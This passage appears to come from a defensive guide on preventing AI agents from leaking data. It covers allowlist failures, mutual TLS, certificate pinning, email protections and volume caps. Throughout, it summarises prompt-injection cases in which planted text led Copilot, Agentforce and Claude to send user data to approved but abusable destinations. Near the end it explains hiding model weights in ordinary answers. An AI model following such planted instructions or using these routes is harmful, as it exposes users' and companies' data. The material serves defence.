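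None of the four rules works for open-ended outreach. A sales agent that writes to new prospects needs to reach people who are not on a list, do not work for the company, have not written first and could have an address at any domain. Nylas suggests dropping the domain check for such agents and relying on volume caps, human approval and checks for unusual recipients. The company could restrict the agent to addresses in its database of sales leads, but if people enter that database by filling in a web form, an attacker can add an address the same way. Restricting what the agent can read may be more useful. If it can read only a brochure and the prospect's own record, a message to the wrong person does limited harm.

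### Whether data can leak to an approved place

Restricting both the network and the recipients keeps a company's data from leaking only if the company checks every route, a trusted party still controls each approved address, no stranger can read what arrives there, and whoever does read it is allowed to see that particular data. Each of these conditions has failed in a commercial product.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a failure of the first assumption. The flaw, also called EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Text in an outsider's email could make Copilot put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's software requested the image automatically, so the attack needed no click, unlike the one on Slack's assistant.

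Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, which ruled out the attacker's server. But one approved address belonged to a preview service for Teams, its workplace chat product, and that service would fetch other addresses on request. Checking the first address was not enough, because the service could send data on to another. With an ordinary redirect, the agent makes the second request itself, so a proxy can check it. Here Microsoft's own service made the second request, where such a proxy could not check it.

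Aim Labs, the security researchers who found the flaw, reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, the month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. More generally, a company can keep services that fetch or forward data on request off its allowlist, or allow only the paths on those services that do neither.

An approved address can also come under new ownership. In July 2025 the firm Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) explains that text planted in a web enquiry form could make an agent collect data about sales leads and send it to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. Salesforce had let that domain expire, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*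 points out that the theft could well have gone unnoticed because the domain was trusted.

Whoever maintained the list had in effect assumed that a trustworthy domain would stay trustworthy. Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that enforcement began on 8 September 2025 and that administrators have to list every external domain their agents need or risk disruption. This stops agents from sending output to unlisted addresses, but the domains customers add can expire too. Each entry should therefore have an owner at the company and a review date. Encryption alone would not solve the problem, because a domain's new owner can get a valid certificate for it.

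The third assumption failed at Anthropic. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a problem with the feature that lets Claude run code. The default network setting, "Package managers only", suggested that Claude could do little more than download software, but the allowlist also included Anthropic's own API, where customers can store files. Planted instructions could make Claude use an attacker's API key to upload a user's data to the attacker's account. Each upload could be as large as 30 megabytes.

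Anthropic controlled the approved address but mistakenly treated it as a single trusted place, even though any customer could store files there and read them back. The company closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that it should not have. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor used the same weakness in January against Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

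Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's interface only if it carries the machine's token for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, a risk similar to the one in EchoLeak. The check has to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

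Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning the agent gets every function available at that address. The same problem can affect any file-sharing site or code host, since strangers have accounts there too. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites with user-generated content. Anthropic also found that well-established isolation software held up while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed, which is a reason to use existing proxy software where possible.

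Finally, data can reach an approved person who should not see it. A January 2025 entry in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describes a case that did not involve AI, in Tableau, the company's software for charts and reports. Companies can filter a database field so that a chart includes only certain values. In affected versions, a feature called filter compression could expose values in the chart that someone added to the field after setting the filter. Salesforce turned the feature off by default.

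The mistake here was assuming that a filter set up for the old data would also cover the new data. A viewer could open the right chart by the approved route and still see data they shouldn't. The weekly report could fail the same way if its query selects every column of the order table and someone adds a column of customer complaints. The query should name the columns it needs, and no one should have permission to read a new column until someone grants it.

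### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode reduces the number of routes by giving up features. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

- Web browsing uses only cached pages, so search results may be out of date or missing.
- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, and may not retrieve them from the web.
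- Deep research, which prepares long reports from web sources, and agent mode are unavailable.
- Users cannot let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse.

Users can still upload files and generate images. Personal accounts also lose some connected features, including personal finance and shopping agents. Restricting images addresses the kind of route EchoLeak used, and cached pages prevent the agent from putting data into a live web request.

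Connected apps are harder to restrict because some people need them for work. In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not turn off every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. It places any action in an untrusted app in the highest risk category. It does the same for write actions in a trusted app when the result is widely visible or the administrator is unsure who can see it, such as a post to a channel that outsiders might have joined.

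Write actions in a trusted app are a medium risk if only trusted people can see the result. Read actions in a trusted app are also a medium risk, but a lower one, because they leave nothing for an attacker to collect. They can still bring sensitive data into the conversation, which an attacker may then try to send out another way. Searching an index that an administrator maintains is also a medium risk, though it can avoid some live requests to outside services.

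By this ranking, the weekly email is a medium risk if the gateway limits it to the six readers, and a high risk if the agent can fill in any address. The ranking depends more on who can see the result than on what the message contains, so regional totals and the full customer table would get the same rating.

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode should substantially reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection but does not guarantee that it will prevent all theft. It names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. Text planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode does not change Codex's network access, which has its own settings. People with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, and the Anthropic exercise suggests that an attacker might persuade some of them to do so.

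Willison (2026) infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. He also quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who says the mode is not for everyone but is worth the lost features for people at higher risk. The trade-off is less attractive for a company that wants ChatGPT's agent mode to prepare its weekly report, because Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off.

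## Checking who is at the other end: mutual TLS and certificate pinning

An allowlist specifies the name of the host that may receive a report, but that name can lead to the wrong machine. An attacker who tampers with DNS can redirect the gateway's connection, and a domain can lapse and pass to a new owner, as could have happened to the one on Salesforce's allowlist. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, lets the gateway check which machine has answered. Mutual TLS and certificate pinning extend this protocol.

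### How a TLS connection works

Suppose Ruth's accounting firm runs an interface where clients' systems can post files. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the firm's server has to identify itself:

1. The gateway connects, and the two sides agree on fresh encryption keys.
2. The server sends its certificate. This file contains the host's name, a public key, an expiry date and the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that the key belongs to that name.
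3. The gateway checks that the name is the one it asked for, that the certificate has not expired, and that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts.
4. The server signs a record of the exchange with its private key, and the gateway verifies the signature using the public key in the certificate. Anyone can copy a certificate, so without this step an impostor could present the firm's.
5. The gateway sends the report over the encrypted connection.

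If a check fails, the gateway should close the connection before it sends any of the report.

Step 3 depends on a list of authorities. Most such lists contain more than 200, according to Gamache and Wall's *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, the current guidance from the software security foundation OWASP. By default, the gateway accepts a certificate for the firm's host from any of them, so an attacker who tricks or bribes one authority and can also redirect the traffic passes every check.

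### What mutual TLS and pinning add

In mutual TLS, the server also asks the client for a certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), an internet standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, requires the client to prove that it holds the matching private key. The firm then knows which client is sending and can refuse a report from an impostor or from an agent that has bypassed its gateway.

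Mutual TLS does little to stop the gateway from sending data to the wrong machine, because an attacker's server can also ask for the gateway's certificate and accept whatever it gets. Protection against a wrong destination still comes from the gateway's check of the server.

Pinning makes that check stricter. MITRE D3FEND's *Certificate Pinning* defines pinning as storing a server's certificate or public key and comparing it with the one the server presents. If another authority wrongly issues a certificate for the firm's host, its key will not match the pinned one and the gateway will refuse the connection. A pin would also stop the new owner of a lapsed domain, who does not have the old key.

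Neither method checks whether the content is permitted. The gateway could send the entire customer table to the right server over a connection that passes both checks. A server's certificate also identifies a host, not an account on it, so checking it could not have prevented the uploads to an attacker's account at Anthropic. If a planted email has misled the agent, its misleading report will still be delivered unaltered.

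### Posting the report to the firm's interface

For the weekly report, the company and the accounting firm could set up the connection as follows:

1. The firm creates a private certificate authority, which issues certificates only for this interface and the systems that use it. It gives the company the authority's own certificate through a separate channel, such as a meeting between the two IT departments.
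2. The gateway generates a key pair and sends the public key to the private authority, which returns a client certificate. The private key never leaves the gateway, and the agent cannot read it.
3. For this connection, the gateway trusts only the private authority. The firm's server likewise accepts client certificates only from that authority.
4. The gateway pins two of the server's public keys, the current one and a backup.
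5. The gateway posts each report with an access token that works only alongside its own certificate.

The restriction in step 3 matters on the firm's side because the server recognises the gateway by the name in its certificate. Campbell and colleagues warn that an attacker could get a certificate with the same name from another authority that the server trusts. They recommend accepting only a few authorities, which the two sides agree on in advance.

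On the company's side, step 3 already provides most of the protection a pin would, because the gateway rejects certificates from all public authorities. The pin in step 4 helps only if the private authority makes a mistake or someone breaks into it.

With a single partner, the two sides could do without a certificate authority for the client certificate, because the standard also allows the gateway to sign its own certificate, which the firm registers beforehand. But the firm must then get the new certificate at every renewal, either by hand or from an address where the company publishes it. With an authority, the gateway can renew its certificate under the same name without the firm changing anything.

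The firm has to replace the server's key from time to time, and immediately if someone steals it. *HTTP Public-Key-Pinning explained* (Taubert, 2014) describes a backup pin as a key outside the server's current certificate chain, ready for when the certificate expires or the authority has to revoke it. For example, the gateway might pin both the server's current key, K₁, and a backup key, K₂.

- The firm switches the server to K₂. The next report goes through because the gateway already accepts that key.
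- The firm generates K₃ and sends its fingerprint to the company through the agreed channel. The company pins K₃ and removes K₁.
- The firm waits for confirmation before it ever uses K₃.

If someone has stolen K₁, the company should remove the pin for K₁ at once, without waiting for K₃. Until it does, the thief can impersonate the server with K₁ and a copy of the server's old certificate, if that certificate is still valid.

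Many interfaces use OAuth, a standard in which a program obtains an access token and includes it in each request. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. If the agent could read a log containing the gateway's token, a planted instruction could get the agent to reveal the token.

A certificate-bound token prevents this misuse. The gateway requests the token over a mutual TLS connection, and the firm's authorisation server ties the token to a hash of the gateway's certificate, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with a different certificate. When the gateway posts a report, the interface hashes the certificate from that connection and rejects the request if the result differs from the hash tied to the token, so a thief would need the gateway's private key as well as the token.

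The same check can help with the wrong-account problem. If an attacker persuaded the agent to supply a token for the attacker's account, bound to the attacker's certificate, the interface would reject it because the gateway connects with a different certificate. This works only if the interface refuses unbound tokens, so the gateway should also ignore any token that comes from the agent.

Renewing the client certificate invalidates the tokens tied to the old one. The gateway then has to request a new token and try again. Campbell and colleagues suggest treating the invalidated token like an ordinary expired one. A gateway without this step would work for months and then fail after the certificate is renewed.

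If the firm's TLS connections end at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over several servers, the load balancer receives the gateway's certificate and has to pass its details to the interface behind it. The standard does not specify how. If the interface accepted those details from any machine that could reach it, an attacker inside the firm's network could forge them.

### Changes to public certificates

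Running a private authority takes extra work. Until recently, a company could often avoid it by using its public website certificate as a client certificate too, but that option is disappearing. Each certificate lists its permitted uses, and Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires that, from 15 March 2027, the public authorities Chrome trusts issue certificates for server use only.

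Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, closed its last option for client certificates on 8 July 2026, following the plan in its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025). According to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*, DigiCert will stop issuing public TLS certificates that allow client authentication on 1 March 2027, but those already issued will work until they expire. Under today's 200-day maximum lifetime, the last of them will expire around mid-September 2027. If a company ignores the change, a routine renewal could leave its gateway unable to identify itself to the servers it connects to.

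Chrome's policy does not apply to private authorities, and Let's Encrypt argues that private authorities are better for many uses of client certificates. DigiCert recommends its private service for strictly internal needs and a shared authority, X9, for connections between organisations. DigiCert sells both, so its advice is not neutral. A shared authority makes more sense for a company with dozens of partners than for one that sends a weekly file to its auditor.

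The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) also cuts the maximum lifetime of public certificates from 398 days to 47 in stages. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the first cut took effect in March 2026, and *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the later dates.

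| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Fewest certificates to cover a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

Some authorities are shortening certificate lifetimes faster. *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028.

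The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue. The domain may have a new owner since then, or the authority may have made a mistake. An authority can revoke a bad certificate, but the Forum considers revocation too unreliable to depend on, whereas software consistently enforces expiry dates. Shorter lifetimes therefore limit how long a domain's former owner can impersonate it, but they do not help against a new owner, who can keep renewing.

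A pin on a whole certificate breaks at every renewal, so under the 47-day limit it would break at least once every seven weeks. A pin on the public key survives renewal if the firm keeps the same key, but Gamache and Wall point out that many companies require a new key for each certificate. That limit does not apply to certificates from private authorities, so the company and the accounting firm can choose their own lifetimes if they use one. Pinning is therefore easiest to maintain on a private connection, although it adds the least protection there.

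### When a pin stops delivery

If the server's key changes and the pin does not, the gateway refuses a genuine server. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), the web's largest experiment with pinning, ended mainly because of this problem. It let a website send browsers a list of its keys to enforce on later visits. A browser could receive an updated list only over a connection that passed the old one, so a mistake could lock visitors out and leave the site no way to send a correction. DigiCert's *Benefits of Public Key Pinning* adds that many sites never specified a backup key. The browsers that supported HPKP had all dropped it by 2019.

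People also forget that pins exist. When the internet services company Cloudflare stopped using DigiCert as a certificate authority, it warned customers several times to update or remove their pins. Cloudflare's *Avoiding downtime* reports that almost all the customers who still had disruptions did not know they had a pin.

OWASP has reversed its advice on certificate pinning. In 2013 it told developers that they "should probably pin all the time". Gamache and Wall now discourage pinning in nearly all cases, because browser makers require certificate authorities to pass an annual audit and remove those that break the rules. Gamache and Wall would limit pinning to mobile apps where one party controls both the app and the server.

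The accounting firm's interface meets neither condition, since two organisations have to coordinate every change of key. For most partners, it is better to trust a single private authority and leave out the key pin. A pin is easier to justify when the company runs both ends, or when a leak would be so serious that a late report hardly matters. In either case, the gateway should hold the report and alert someone if the pin doesn't match. If it retried without the pin, an attacker could bypass the pin by causing a mismatch.

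Pinning a public certificate authority instead of the server's key avoids problems each time the server's certificate is renewed, but authorities' keys change too. Chrome is phasing out authorities whose keys are more than 15 years old, and from September 2027 it will normally accept at most two root certificates from each owner.

If the firm insists on a public certificate, it can still reduce the risk of a wrongly issued one without using a pin. It can publish a Certification Authority Authorization record, a DNS entry that names the only authorities allowed to issue certificates for its domain. It can also check the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of newly issued certificates, for any it did not request. The company cannot publish the authorization record itself, so it has to ask the firm to do so.

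Pinning also conflicts with proxies that inspect encrypted traffic. To decrypt the connection, the proxy presents its own certificate, which has the right name but a different key, so the pin check fails. Mutual TLS also fails because the proxy cannot sign with the gateway's private key. Adding the proxy's key to the pins would restore delivery, but the proxy would then decide which servers to trust.

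A better solution is to inspect traffic from the agent's sandbox but exempt the gateway's connection to the firm. The gateway checks the report before encrypting it, so the company loses little by not inspecting it again. The exemption should cover only connections from the gateway to the firm's host.

### What email can check

Email is harder because the sender never connects to the reader. The report passes through the company's relay and the firm's mail server before Ruth's mail program fetches it. Mutual TLS between the gateway and the relay lets the relay refuse mail from anything else, including the agent. But it identifies only the next machine, not the person who opens the message.

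Encryption between the relay and the firm's server is often optional. The relay connects in plain text, and the server offers to encrypt with a command called STARTTLS. *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker who deletes this offer can make the relay send the message unencrypted. An attacker who alters the DNS record for the firm's mail server can redirect the message to another machine.

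MTA-STS addresses both attacks. The firm lists its mail servers in a policy on a secure web page, and the relay downloads and stores the policy. If the policy is in "enforce" mode, the relay must not deliver to a server that is missing from the list, does not offer encryption or has no valid certificate. In "testing" mode, the relay may deliver anyway.

The relay has to support this itself, because a sender that uses a relay applies the policy of the relay's domain, not the reader's. If an attacker blocks the relay from looking up the reader's policy and the relay has no stored copy, it delivers the message as though no policy existed. The sample policy in the standard lasts exactly seven days, so the stored copy could expire just before each weekly report goes out. Margolis and colleagues recommend longer lifetimes and a daily refresh.

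DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities) puts details of the mail server's certificate or key in DNS, where DNSSEC, a system of signatures, protects them. DNSSEC also lets the relay confirm that a record does not exist, so an attacker cannot hide one by blocking a reply. The firm's domain has to support DNSSEC, which Margolis and colleagues acknowledge is not always practical. Like a pin, a DANE record can stop delivery if the firm forgets to update it.

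Both methods protect the message only in transit. The firm's mail server can still read it, and so can anyone with access to Ruth's mailbox. S/MIME, a standard for encrypting and signing email, encrypts the message itself with a public key from Ruth's certificate, so only her private key can decrypt it. The gateway can also sign the message, which lets her check where it came from.

The gateway has to encrypt the message after its other checks, because a scanner cannot read encrypted text. It also needs Ruth's genuine certificate. If the agent could supply the certificate, an attacker could plant one with her name and the attacker's key. S/MIME usually leaves the subject line readable, so details such as "Leeds bakery: £40,000 overdue" should not go there.

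### A link instead of an attachment

The company could instead keep the report on its own server and email Ruth a link to a page where she has to log in. If the message goes to the wrong person, that person cannot open the report. The company can also see who has opened the report and withdraw it if someone notices a mistake, but it cannot recall a copy that Ruth has already downloaded.

The login has to verify who the reader is, because a link that opens the report for anyone who has it protects little more than an attachment does. If a reader can reset the password by email alone, an intruder in Ruth's mailbox can get in, so the page should ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. The gateway should create the link and set who may open it. If the agent could do either, a planted instruction could add a reader or put customer data in the link's address, as in the attack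 on Slack's assistant.

A link is better when the report contains details about individual customers, or when it goes to someone outside the company who can manage another login. An attachment is probably good enough for regional totals sent to five managers on the company's own mail server. A weekly email that asks people to click and log in also gives attackers a familiar message to imitate.

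## Limiting how much can leave

The gateway can now restrict the weekly report to its six readers and check which machine receives the auditor's copy. But a report that reaches the right people can still contain too much data. If the agent attached the whole customer table instead of the week's totals, the recipient and connection checks would pass it, and one wrong label could get it past the reader sets too. A volume cap still limits how much data leaves when the other checks fail.

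The problem is older than AI agents. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that even the bill for the service could carry data, and so could the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which another program could observe. He used the term "covert channels" for routes like the second, which aren't meant for communication.

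Closing every covert channel is difficult, so the US Department of Defense set acceptable rates instead. The Orange Book, its 1985 security standard, accepts covert channels below 1 bit per second in most settings and classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high. A limit of 1 bit per second would prevent the theft of a large file but barely delay the theft of an encryption key. At that rate, a two-terabyte file would take about 500,000 years to leave, while a 32-byte key would take just over four minutes.

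### What to count, and over what period

Whoever sets a cap has to choose a unit, a period, which exports to add together, and whether to count data when the agent reads it or when the agent sends the data out. Bytes are the simplest unit to start with.

If a cap of 700 KB a week applies to calendar weeks, an agent could send 700 KB late on Sunday and another 700 KB just after midnight. A rolling period prevents this by applying the cap to the total sent in the last seven days, but the gateway then has to store the time and size of every recent export.

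A token bucket is a common alternative that stores only a balance and the time of its last update. The agent starts with an allowance of B bytes. Each export reduces the balance by its size, and the gateway refuses any export larger than the balance. The balance grows back at r bytes a day but never rises above B. Over t days the agent can therefore spend at most what it started with plus what it has earned:

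sent(t) ≤ B + r·t

With B = 200 KB and r = 100 KB a day, at most 200 + 100 × 30 = 3,200 KB (3.2 MB) can leave in 30 days. If a customer record takes 200 bytes, that is 16,000 records, which may be the company's entire customer table.

B has to be large enough for the biggest legitimate export, but r can often be much smaller. Suppose the weekly email is 30 KB and the gateway counts each of the six copies, for a total of 180 KB. An r of 30 KB a day restores that amount in six days, in time for the next report. The 30-day maximum falls to 200 + 30 × 30 = 1,100 KB, or 5,500 records.

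These figures assume a single agent. If every agent has its own bucket, ten agents can send ten times as much, and an agent that can start helper agents can give itself a larger allowance. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, built at Amazon, that prevents this for model calls. An agent has to lend part of its own allowance to any helper it starts, and the system refuses a loan larger than what the agent has left. The same rule would work for limits on exported bytes.

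A company can also add up exports by recipient, which catches two agents that each send half of a table to the same person. Adding them up by source catches an agent that sends the halves to two people who then combine them. With any shared cap, one busy agent can use up the allowance and delay everyone else's reports, so it makes sense to give the weekly report its own allowance within the total for the customer database.

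### Counting people instead of bytes

Bytes are a poor measure of what a reader learns, though they are easy to count. The 3.2 MB that holds 16,000 full records could hold 160,000 email addresses of 20 bytes each, and more with compression. A 2 MB chart of regional sales would use most of the month's allowance but reveal nothing about any individual customer.

A limit often works better if it counts the distinct customers whose data left during the period. If an agent sends the customer table in fifty small pieces over a month, each piece adds new customers to the count, however the agent formats or compresses it. A customer who appears in four weekly reports that month is counted only once.

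The gateway keeps a list of the customers it has already counted and uses lineage to trace whose rows went into each message. Searching the text for names can miss customers, because the model may write "the Leeds bakery" instead of the customer's name. The cautious approach is to count every customer whose row entered the agent's context, just as a summary inherits the reader set of everything the agent has read.

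A cap on the number of people would still let an agent export ten years of orders, complaints and payment details for one customer. A cap on records would catch that, so the two work well together, for example 25 customers and 200 records a week. A cap on messages or recipients does little to limit what each message contains, but it can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or writing to hundreds of strangers. None of these caps would stop an agent from releasing two averages that together reveal a salary. Catching that requires comparing each release with earlier ones.

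### A limit based on what the agent has read

An agent can't leak data it never had. Eisenach and colleagues use this to design a ledger with two running totals for each kind of data, such as payroll. One counts the bytes of that kind that the agent has read. The other counts the bytes it has sent since it first read any. The leak cannot exceed either total:

leak ≤ min(total read, total sent)

The limit on reading comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The payroll affects the agent's internal state, and the state produces the output. If I(X; Y) stands for how much Y reveals about X, then

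I(payroll; output) ≤ I(payroll; state) ≤ payroll bytes read

because processing can lose information about the payroll but cannot create any. The limit on sending holds because a message of a given length cannot carry more information than fits in it. Since both limits hold, the smaller one applies.

If the agent reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has sent 100 bytes in total and leaked at most min(64, 100) = 64 bytes of payroll data. If the gateway took the minimum for each request separately, it would get 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is more than the agent ever read. The gateway should therefore keep running totals of bytes read and bytes sent, and take the minimum of the two totals.

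The ledger counts the full length of each outgoing message against the limit for every kind of data the agent has read, because the agent could hide any of that data in any part of the text. A long-running agent would keep using up its payroll limit weeks after it last opened the payroll. Starting a new session for each report avoids this, provided the agent cannot save the payroll to a file and read it back with the counters at zero. In the L3M design, each saved file has a record of what went into it, tied to a hash of its contents. A file without a matching record counts at its full size under the strictest label.

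The limit on reading does little if the reporting agent reads a 3.2 MB customer table just to work out six regional totals. If it runs the finance director's fixed query instead, it might read only 100 bytes a week, and it cannot reveal more than that about the week's orders, however many emails it sends. Reducing what the agent reads can therefore limit leaks more than tightening the cap on what it sends.

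The same reasoning gives exact limits for very restricted messages. Eisenach and colleagues describe one agent that holds private source code and has no network access, and another that can search the web but can't see the code. The first sends the second a research question, padded to a fixed width of k bytes. However much the second agent sends to the outside world, it can reveal at most 8 × k bits about the code. The padding matters because length also carries information. A message of 1 to 1,024 blank spaces can convey up to 10 bits. The number and timing of messages can carry information too, so the company has to fix them or count them toward the limit.

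If the agent can only choose among N prepared messages, each choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, as with the fixed web addresses discussed earlier. For example, an agent that tells the auditor each week whether the totals are "final", "provisional" or "late" reveals at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits a week. That adds up to about 82 bits a year, roughly the information in a random 12-character password. The limit applies only if someone other than the agent wrote the messages. Otherwise, they count as ordinary text.

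Eisenach and colleagues have designed the ledger but not yet built it. The working version of L3M limits quantities such as bytes and model calls, but doesn't track what kind of data they carry. The mathematics is sound, but the limit holds only if the ledger counts every route by which data can enter or leave. There is no practical evidence yet of how often the limit would stop useful work.

### When a small leak does most of the harm

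A cap is usually justified as a way to limit harm even if every other control fails, but it does this only if harm grows with volume. That is roughly true of a customer list, since a spammer gains much less from 100 addresses than from 100,000. A cap does little to protect a password or a 32-byte key, because either would fit under almost any cap that lets a weekly report through.

Volume limits are less effective against agents because agents can search data before sending it. A thief with ordinary software may copy a whole archive and look for passwords later, which creates a large transfer to detect. A hijacked agent could read the archive where it is and send only the line with the password.

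Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, tested a cap that counts information instead of bytes. In their system, a small model on the user's device reads a private document and writes an answer together with a larger model in the cloud. The cloud model sees only the answer so far and what the user has approved, such as the question. The device keeps a running total of how far the document shifts each word's probability from what it would be based on the cloud model's replies alone. Once the total reaches a set limit, the document stops influencing the answer.

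The budget is measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The researchers tested it on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose numbers they hid from the cloud. They also calculated the cloud's best possible chance of guessing a random six-digit code in the document.

| Budget per answer | MuSiQue score (0 to 1) | GSM8K problems solved | Guaranteed limit on guessing the code |
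|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 0.097 | 1.2% | 1 in a million |
| 4 nats | 0.121 | not listed | 34% |
| 16 nats | 0.157 | 1.2% | none |
| Unlimited | 0.158 | 76.9% | none |

On MuSiQue, a budget of 16 nats kept almost all the benefit of the private document. On GSM8K, the same budget gave no benefit, because a worked solution uses the private numbers at almost every step. A budget of 16 nats is also large enough to reveal a whole random six-digit code, which contains only ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats.

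In a test with 48 questions that asked for the code outright, the code appeared 46 times without a budget and never under the 16-nat budget. This is encouraging, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. Reducing the guaranteed limit to one chance in a thousand would take a budget of about 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room to use the document. Budgets also add up across answers. By the same formula, two answers at 4 nats each raise the limit from 34% to about 63%.

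The MuSiQue result is also less impressive than it looks, because the small model scored 0.150 without sending anything to the cloud. The models tested had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But with any model, a budget large enough to be useful is also large enough to leak a short secret, so passwords and keys need a rule that keeps them out of the agent's context.

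### Why caps suit model weights

The weights of a large AI model, the numbers that training produces, are so large that copying them should cause unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its models' weights. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which any company that sets a cap will have to do.

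In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the weights were several terabytes in size. At the reporting agent's 100 KB a day, exporting two terabytes would take about 55,000 years. The limits were still in place in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary. But the public report redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the limits work.

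A company that serves a popular model cannot set its limit near 100 KB a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. If the model is 1 TB and its answers add up to 1,000 GB a day, the attacker could send out the whole model in about a day without exceeding normal traffic.

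The defence reruns the model with the same random seed and flags words that it was very unlikely to have produced. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. For an attacker, this is equivalent to a volume limit at least 200 times as strict, but it doesn't reduce service to customers.

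Rinberg and colleagues point out that leaking a model over months or years may be worthless, because the model could be out of date before the attacker has all of it. Customer records, by contrast, are useful as soon as each one arrives, and an address may stay correct for years. Rinberg and colleagues also give an example of a fast theft, in which 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. No single server sends much, so the limit has to cover the total across all servers, and the same applies to customer records.

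### Testing the units on a real theft

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot lets website visitors contact a company. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and the tokens gave the attackers access to those Salesforce accounts. Like an AI agent that exports data, Drift was a trusted program with standing access to private records, although the attackers did not hijack an AI agent.

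Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in on 12 August and spent the next days studying the system, including counting accounts and looking up the limits on Salesforce's programming interface. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a single bulk job that took less than three and a half minutes, then deleted the job to hide it. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

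The timeline gives a fair idea of which caps on the chatbot would have worked.

| Cap on | Would it have caught the theft? |
|---|---|
| Requests | Probably not, because one bulk job copied all the cases |
| Bytes | Only if close to the chatbot's normal use, because the attacker took text and left the attachments |
| Records | Yes, because a chatbot that takes new enquiries has no need to read every old case |
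| Distinct customers | Yes, and it would also have caught a slower theft over several days |
| Recipients | No, because the data went to one place |

A Google advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), lists a query that could return up to 10,000 cases at once. A cap of a few hundred records would have stopped it on the first attempt, which supports the case for counting records.

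Salesforce, or a proxy in front of it, would also have had to apply the cap by counting records as the chatbot's account read them. The data went straight from Salesforce to the attacker, so a gateway that checked Cloudflare's outgoing email would have detected nothing. This is a strong reason to count records when they are read as well as when they are sent.

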